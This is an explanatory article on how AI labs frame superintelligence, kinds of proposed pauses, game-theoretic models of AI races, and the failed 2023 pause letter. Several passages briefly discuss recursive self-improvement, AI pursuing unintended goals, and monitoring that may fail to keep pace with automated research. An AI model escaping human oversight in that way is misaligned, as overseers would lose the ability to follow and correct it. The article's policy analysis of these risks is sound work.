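# How AI labs describe superintelligence as a goal, and how competition between them affects calls to pause

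## What superintelligence, frontier training and a pause mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies that train the most capable AI models say they are building it, and some have named research divisions after it. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have asked for a pause in the most advanced training or a ban on superintelligence, and in 2026 some of the companies also began to ask for a slowdown. Competition complicates all these requests because a company or country that stops alone may be overtaken by one that continues.

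### Superintelligence and AGI

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which applies the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't meet this definition however well it plays, because it does only one thing. Neither does a system that only matches a good specialist in every field. Newspapers tend to use a weaker definition. In *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, Das (2025) writes of machines more intelligent than the smartest humans, but doesn't specify how much more.

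Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. AI's abilities improve unevenly, so a developer may not clearly reach AGI first and superintelligence later, as the definitions suggest. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models and combines the results in a score called the Intelligence Index, gave a very hard exam to the two strongest models of October 2026. Both got 78% on the reasoning questions, but 58% and 50% on the knowledge questions. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in November that the company's GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and adds that the same model is bad at working out what its user wanted. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the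 New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

Whether a model with uneven abilities counts as AGI depends on the definition. It may well count if AGI means human-level performance averaged across tasks. If AGI requires human-level performance at every task, the model doesn't count, and probably won't until its best abilities are far beyond any person's. Under that stricter definition, AGI and superintelligence could arrive at nearly the same time. This matters for policy because a regulator enforcing a rule that takes effect at superintelligence would need a way to measure whether a lab has reached it.

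### How a lab makes a frontier model

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The work has roughly four overlapping stages.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. A neural network processes enormous amounts of text and other data, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make it better at predicting what comes next. The standard score for this is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that actually followed. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better.

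In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or solving a mathematical problem, and the lab rewards the attempts that succeed. Much of a model's skill at long chains of reasoning comes from this stage. The lab then tests the model for ability and dangerous behaviour, sometimes with outsiders. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists the AI Security Institute (a British government body), Frontier Design and METR among those who tried Fable 5.2 before its release. A lab can also limit who gets each version of a model. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 is for the public, and Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, is for organisations that pass a verification programme. Other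 developers publish their models' weights ("open-weight" models), and nobody can recall the weights after that.

Proposals to pause differ in which of these stages they cover. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, whereas Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models for six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A lab that delays only pre-training can still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning. Holding back only a release leaves the stronger model available to the lab's own staff, who may use it to build the next one.

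### Recursive self-improvement

That last possibility is called recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes models that build their successors without relying on human adjustments in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. A model would suggest a change to the training method, write the code, run the experiment and read the results. The changes that worked would go into the next model, which would do each of these steps a little better or faster. As long as people choose the experiments and check the results, their working speed limits how fast the cycle can run.

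OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their own models are already speeding up their research and development, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. By Anthropic's own account, relayed by the Hindustan Times, an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop. Writing, testing and reviewing code is also a good part of AI research, although this project was not itself AI research.

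According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI regards automated research as useful, partly because it could speed up safety work, but opposes fully autonomous research until it can be done safely. The worry is that people would lose practical control over research they could no longer follow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027 and that methods of monitoring it might not keep up.

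### Kinds of pause

People use "pause" loosely for several different things. The table gives the main kinds in their typical form; individual proposals vary.

| Proposal | What stops | Who must agree | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause by one company | Some of its own training, testing or release | That company | Its own decision, usually after new safeguards |
| Pause conditional on rivals | Frontier training at each participating lab, or training past an agreed level | The rival labs, in some versions their governments too | An agreed safety milestone, or a rival's refusal to keep to the deal |
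| General moratorium | All training above some size or capability | Every frontier lab, or governments able to compel them | A fixed date or a stated condition |
| Prohibition | Building superintelligence; work on weaker AI goes on | Governments, and eventually most of the powerful ones | Stated conditions, which developers might never meet |
| Pacing | Nothing; capability gains slow down | The leading labs, voluntarily or under law | No set end; the pace can rise as safety work catches up |
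| Speed limit on self-improvement | Nothing outright; AI systems develop their successors more slowly, for example because of a waiting period | Labs that automate their research, or a government | Better human oversight of automated research |

The second column does not show how much people disagree about feasibility. Martin attributes the preference for pacing over pausing to a kind of fatalism in the industry. On this view, if the technology can be invented, someone will eventually invent it, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most one can hope for is to slow development enough to get safeguards in place. Those who want a prohibition reject the premise that someone will inevitably invent it. But even pacing requires some assurance about rivals, because in Martin's account neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without knowing that the other will not take advantage.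 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has turned to legislation for part of the answer, with a five-part plan that thezvi reports in *AI #197*.

Some proposals fit two rows. Pachocki asked developers to commit to common limits, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Such a limit restricts no lab until one reaches it, and then it works as a pause for that lab, conditional on the others stopping at the same limit. OpenAI's leaders took up the idea on 30 November and cited the competitive disadvantage of their September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They left open who would enforce the limits.

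### The developers and the distances between them

How much a pause would cost depends on how closely the others follow. These are the main developers, with November release dates from TecAdmin:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.
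- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini; Google brought out three new Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models and has a division called Superintelligence Labs.
- xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes Grok and appears in recent rankings as SpaceXAI.
- Microsoft, a major backer of OpenAI, announced its own team under Mustafa Suleyman in November 2025 to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", AI in the service of people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.
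- Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, set out with superintelligence as its only product.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi. Its Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).
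- DeepSeek, also Chinese, upset stock markets in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost less than comparable American ones.
- Z.ai, or Zhipu, makes the GLM models, most recently GLM-5.3 in August.
- Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, makes Qwen and launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November.

The list of developers could be longer in China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. That would make any agreement among developers harder to reach there.

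The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close together in late 2026. On the Intelligence Index of 27 October, Anthropic's scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place in November. It scored 65, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows that it needed the most expensive setting, which cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task. One setting lower, thezvi found the leading models tied at 62.

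User votes rank the companies differently. On the Arena platform, where people compare anonymous answers, Google held the top three places for general use in the last full week of November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Meta's Muse Wonder tied on points with Google's third model, Fable 5.2 came eighth, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. Anthropic held the top three places for building web pages. None of these companies has a lead on any measure that would obviously survive a pause of several months.

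The gap between the United States and China is wider and harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one capability scale, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have followed an average of seven months behind, ranging from four to 14. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI also saw the gap widening, but The Decoder objects that independent measurements show it holding steady. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

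Two measurements from the autumn of how far Chinese models trail American ones seem to conflict. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that on 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3% on the LiveBench test. By 27 November, the best American model scored 65 on the Intelligence Index and the best Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New American models explain part of the difference, but the choice of test probably explains more. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October so that 60% of it rested on private questions or answers, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12.

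Converting the gap into months adds uncertainty because labs release models at intervals. Analysts can date a trailing model by the frontier model just above or just below it, or they can compare smooth curves through both series. scaling01 prefers the curves in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and says the gap may grow to nine. About seven months seems a fair central estimate, give or take a few months.

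The forecast of nine months depends on tighter American rules about renting chips to Chinese firms and on new defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models in September, but several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on it. If Chinese labs can keep their pace without distillation, a pause that bound only American companies could last a little over half a year before the Chinese labs caught up. If they rely heavily on distillation, an American pause would slow them as well.

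## Models of an AI race and what they say about stopping

When AI developers are a few months apart, the leader risks losing its lead by stopping, and those behind have a reason to hurry. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models of this situation, changing one assumption at a time to see whether the developers still race. The models are too simple to predict what any real company will do, but they are useful mainly for finding out which facts the case for a pause depends on.

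### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that later authors often return to, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

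A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team minds the rival winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster and would take almost any risk rather than lose.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level s. The follower can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, and then its AI works with a probability of at most s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

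s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's payoff is s, so it wants to win with as much safety as it can. It chooses Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Strictly, this is the safest of several equilibria (sets of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice). In the others, the follower takes less care than would be best for it, and the leader has to match it.

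Suppose the lead is 0.2. If enmity is also 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and still win, so the probability of disaster is zero. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4 and the probability of disaster rises to 60%. If enmity is 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. The same team wins in all three cases, but the threat of being overtaken is enough to make it reduce its safety level.

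Capabilities are random in the full model, so the overall risk is an average over all possible leads. The table applies the paper's formulas to three settings. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
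| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

More surprisingly, the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions, whereas teams without this information all choose the same moderate level of precaution. Once teams know their own capability, also knowing their rivals' can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the conditions. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them, and point out that secrecy about capability can get in the way of trust.

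### A minimum standard and a one-sided pause

The paper doesn't cover safety regulation, but its two-team case extends to it easily. Suppose a regulator requires both teams to keep their safety at or above a minimum m. The follower can no longer threaten to go below m, so the leader is sure to win with any safety level up to m + Δ. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, a minimum of 0.5 lets the leader choose 0.7, and the probability of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. A minimum of 0.8 removes the risk. A very low minimum may have no effect. At an enmity of 0.5, for instance, the follower threatens to go down to 0.2, so a minimum has to be higher than that to matter.

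If the rule binds only the leader, to a safety level of 0.7, the follower overtakes with a safety level just under 0.5. The probability of disaster is then about 50%, still lower than 80%. But the leader has lost the race, and at an enmity of 1 it gets nothing from its rival's success. A company may therefore refuse to bind itself alone even when doing so would make everyone safer.

A pause is harder to represent because the model does not include time. The simplest way is to treat it as lost capability. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader whose pause cuts its lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the probability of disaster from 60% to 80%. If it pauses until the other team leads by 0.1, the probability is also 80%. The danger disappears only if the pause lasts until the other team leads by 0.5 and no longer has to worry about being caught. If the follower pauses instead, the lead widens and the probability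 falls, for example to 40% at a lead of 0.3.

This calculation understates the benefit of a pause by leaving out safety research done in the meantime. It also overstates how careful a developer with no close rival would be. The model assumes such a developer always takes full care, but real companies have other reasons to hurry, such as pressure from investors.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

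Whether two developers could agree to stop depends on what each would do if it were certain the other would stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race anyway, while in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each would stop. The two tables below use invented payoffs, with company A's listed first.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B stops | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

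Assurance game:

| | B stops | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two games differ only in that the 3s and 4s are swapped. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if B stops, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. Racing is better by one point either way, so both companies race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. In the assurance game, each company does best by doing what the other does, so both stopping and both racing are stable outcomes.

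Let p be the probability A assigns to B stopping. In the assurance game, stopping is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so A stops if p is above 50%. Inspections that raise p from 40% to 60% would therefore be enough to make A stop. If stopping while B races were disastrous for A, worth −6 instead of 0, p would have to exceed 87.5%, and inspections would have to raise p much further.

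In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p is high enough to make a company stop. Even if it is certain its rival has stopped, it gets 4 points for racing and only 3 for stopping. Verification alone is therefore not enough. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by penalising racing by more than one point, and would then need inspections to know whom to penalise.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, used this kind of table in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They name five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that the other side will cooperate, a large gain if both do, a small loss for whoever cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a large loss if nobody cooperates. They also point out that companies deal with each other repeatedly. If cheating leads to later retaliation, a repeated prisoner's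 dilemma can come to resemble an assurance game, and it then matters whether each company can see what its rival did.

Askell and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing on everything else. That is closer to the minimum standard above than to a pause. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have raised the minimum level of safety. Voluntary standards have a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator backs the inspection body.

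They recommend that the sides take turns becoming more open in small steps, so that neither can gain much by cheating at any one step. They admit that the two-by-two table is crude, because companies can be more or less careful and it may be unclear whether one has broken an agreement. In a dispute about whether a training run violated a pause, each side could honestly believe that the other had defected.

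### Which game the developers are in

Some developers talk as though they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements don't commit the companies to anything, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to make them.

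Analysts also disagree. The title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the pessimistic reading, but according to RAND, the research institute that published it, Washington and Beijing could also conclude that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first, which would open the way to cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and proliferation to the game could create conditions for cooperation. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, has sliders for readers to enter their own probability of doom, which is useful because the answer depends on how bad and how likely a disaster is compared with losing the race.

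Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when two states would switch from racing to pausing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit and let the harm from losing control, C, be any multiple of the value of winning safely. A state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses runs no such risk.

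For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about who would win, the formulas give thresholds for C of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range of C in which it pauses while the weaker state races to catch up.

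There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers, though they may look encouraging because human extinction would presumably count as more than nine times worse than losing a race. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. More importantly, "pausing" in the formulas means developing with maximum safety. Two pausing states still get superintelligence, without the risk, which is much easier to agree to than giving it up. Governments also act on their own estimate of C, and Roussel and colleagues can show only that concern has been rising since 2023.

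*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. If disaster is equally likely and equally harmful whichever side deploys first, the expected harm cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with letting the other side do so. The developer's decision then depends only on the prize.

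The algebra is right, but it applies only if somebody will deploy anyway and is no more careful than anyone else. If stopping might lead the rival to stop or let a more careful developer win, then stopping makes disaster less likely, and how bad the disaster would be matters to the decision again. The two papers disagree mainly about whether one side's restraint changes the outcome.

### When rivals can see and respond

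In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop the technology until they decide to stop for good, and the danger comes from developing it further, not from using what exists. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would not want to continue even if its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, with no competitor still developing, will stop too.

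This reasoning can fail if a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped. There are then equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, both keep racing until disaster in every equilibrium.

Better monitoring doesn't always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both sides stop early, because each side loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium, so a verification scheme that is only moderately fast could do harm.

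Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again, which makes the model a better fit for pacing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms can go at full tilt, and the danger begins when the most capable firm gets ahead of it. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard of racing, a rate of disaster averaged over the race:

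- Below (1 − g)(α − β), no equilibrium of the basic model keeps two level firms at the pace of safety research for good.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

In their numerical example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leader with a small advantage considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then race, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it gets from racing at once, so it doesn't slow down. If the rival will pace too, the same formulas give about 0.370 for slowing down, or 7% more than racing. The danger is the same in both cases, and the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in the assurance game.

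Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm could race unobserved until it releases the model. If safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can react. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators as a way to detect racing sooner.

This is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader learns how close its rival is and can respond only by cutting its precautions. In the newer models, a firm learns whether its rival has slowed down and can match what the rival does. An agreement to limit the pace of development would probably involve both kinds of information, because an inspector who checks how fast a lab is moving will also see how far it has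 got.

These results assume that firms care only about profit and that safety research proceeds at the same speed whatever they do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has each firm divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and makes doom more likely once AGI arrives, which agrees with the older result about the number of teams. The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. So companies' continued racing isn't good evidence that they expect to benefit from it.

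### Whether the winner keeps the prize

Nearly all of this depends on how much better it is to be first. Several leading models are nearly tied in the late-2026 rankings, which gives little reason to think anyone holds a lead for long. A former governor of India's central bank, now a finance professor in Chicago, argues in Mint that even the first fully self-improving model might be only a month or two ahead. Fast followers could discover better techniques or hire the leader's staff, and he finds a permanent advantage implausible unless the winner disables its competitors. Askell and colleagues raised similar doubts in 2019, arguing that latecomers can learn from the leader's research and that the race may have no finish line, only a lead that companies keep fighting over.

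Those who expect a lasting advantage can reply that the same lead may matter more when progress is faster. If capability doubled every six months, a developer two months ahead would be about 1.26 times as capable as its rival. If self-improving AI doubled it every month, the same lead would make the developer four times as capable. Followers who are never more than two months behind could still face an overwhelming opponent for a while, and the outcome would then depend on whether the leader could use that time to do something irreversible. Nobody has evidence on this yet. Current rankings are a poor guide because people still direct most of the research.

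If followers do catch up, the case for racing is weaker but doesn't disappear. Losing matters less, which lowers e in the older model and lets the leader be more careful. But if the race has no end, close rivals always have a reason to hurry.

The models also assume that the winner benefits if its AI works. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions this for the United States, in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants America to win. It argues that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home, and that China might start a preventive war before the United States achieved it. The possibility of dictatorship makes winning less attractive. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, lowering the value of success from 1 to 0.8 for whichever team achieves it raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.53 and reduces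 the probability of disaster from 60% to 47%.

Preventive war is harder to include in these models because it would make a large lead dangerous in itself, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a large lead makes the leader careful. The threat of force might also restrain both sides. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through threats to sabotage a rival's data centres.

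The remaining risk is misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Some people treat it as a reason to race, so that the most careful developer wins. That works if the others agree on who the most careful developer is. The writer in Mint suspects that they don't, and that each lab's leader believes only he can handle the power well. If so, each would see a rival's success as almost as bad as a disaster. In the two-team model, that means an enmity close to 1. With a lead of 0.2, the probability of disaster is then about 80%, even if one of the leaders is right that he is the most careful.

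## OpenAI names superintelligence and the first pause letter fails, 2023 to 2024

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, no rival offered a language model as capable. An open letter dated 22 March asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none agreed. By the summer of 2024, OpenAI had published a plan for governing superintelligence and had created and then dissolved a team to make it safe. The team's former co-leader was running a new company whose only planned product was superintelligence.

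### The open letter

The letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to Fortune (2023). Its staff wrote the text after consulting AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

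The signatories wanted labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs couldn't arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, audited by outsiders, to ensure that any system following them was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

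The signatories also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that two measures might be important "at some point", and said that point had come. The measures were independent review before training future systems and, for the most advanced developers, a limit on the growth of the computation they used.

Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first to sign. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms that Bengio signed too. By 31 March, the Future of Life Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total had reached 31,810 by August 2026. Some early names were false because the letter leaked onto social media before its release and pranksters added people who had never seen it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

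### Objections to a six-month pause

Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute answered that the computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had kept secret how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so other labs couldn't have known whether their own runs were larger, and someone would have had to choose a number for the threshold.

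The threshold would also have affected the labs unequally. Everyone except OpenAI could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4, so the pause would mainly have taken away OpenAI's lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead makes the leader take fewer precautions once the race resumes. The letter addressed this with shared safety rules, which would have worked like the minimum standard discussed above if the labs had agreed on them within six months.

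The signatories had asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability law and public money for safety research, but the institute conceded that these would take longer than six months. It hoped the pause would build political will and give the companies time to coordinate. The pause would have ended after six months whether or not anyone had made progress on safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction from AI, wanted an indefinite worldwide stop and declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

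Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that a pause would simply benefit China. The institute replied that six months was not long enough for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building an AI they can't control. Later measurements partly support the institute's first claim. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, slightly longer than the proposed pause, although some lags were shorter. The second claim depends on how likely loss of control is, which the two sides disagreed about.

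Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, raised another objection in September 2023. She argued that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so labs would make a sudden and more dangerous jump when it ended. The computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, it would jump by a factor of two after a six-month pause and by a factor of 64 after a three-year pause. A factor of 64 is roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Epoch AI's figures. The objection is therefore weak against the letter's six-month pause and much stronger against a long one, unless the pause also discourages companies from buying chips.

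The hardest objection to answer was about enforcement. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said there was no realistic way to stop every team from scaling up its models unless governments stepped in, which he opposed. The signatories had asked for verification without saying who would carry it out, and no agency then had the power to inspect a training run. In terms of the assurance game, the Future of Life Institute believed that the labs would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. It thought a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure, but this would work only if each lab believed the others would keep the commitment.

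Some researchers rejected the letter for a different reason. Its first reference is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of language models. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on that paper said the letter dwelt on hypothetical future minds and distracted from harm companies were already doing. The institute said it cared about both.

### What the labs did in those six months

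OpenAI may have come closest to doing what the letter asked. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". He also said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. But OpenAI did not commit to holding off and invited nobody to check, so its rivals had no reason to slow down in response.

Google merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind in April and announced in May that it was training a new model called Gemini. When Gemini came out in December, Google claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 tests. If that was true, Google had probably spent part of the six months on the kind of training run the signatories wanted to stop.

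In April, TechCrunch described a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, and predicted that the developers of the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This prediction implied to investors that a pause could be very expensive. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July and published the first company safety framework in September. Labs did adopt some rules in this period, though each wrote its own.

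Musk had registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter. He announced the company as xAI in July, and it released its first model, Grok, in November. His critics saw his signature as an attempt to hold OpenAI back while he caught up. He may instead have sincerely preferred a joint pause and decided to compete when he didn't get one. A newcomer below the GPT-4 threshold would have lost nothing from the pause in the short run, so we can't infer his motive from his signature.

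No government imposed the moratorium that the letter had proposed as a fallback, but some of the letter's smaller requests had more success. In October 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a form of the tracking that the signatories had wanted. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

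### OpenAI's plan for governing superintelligence

Two months after the letter, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever defined superintelligence in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies of the day.

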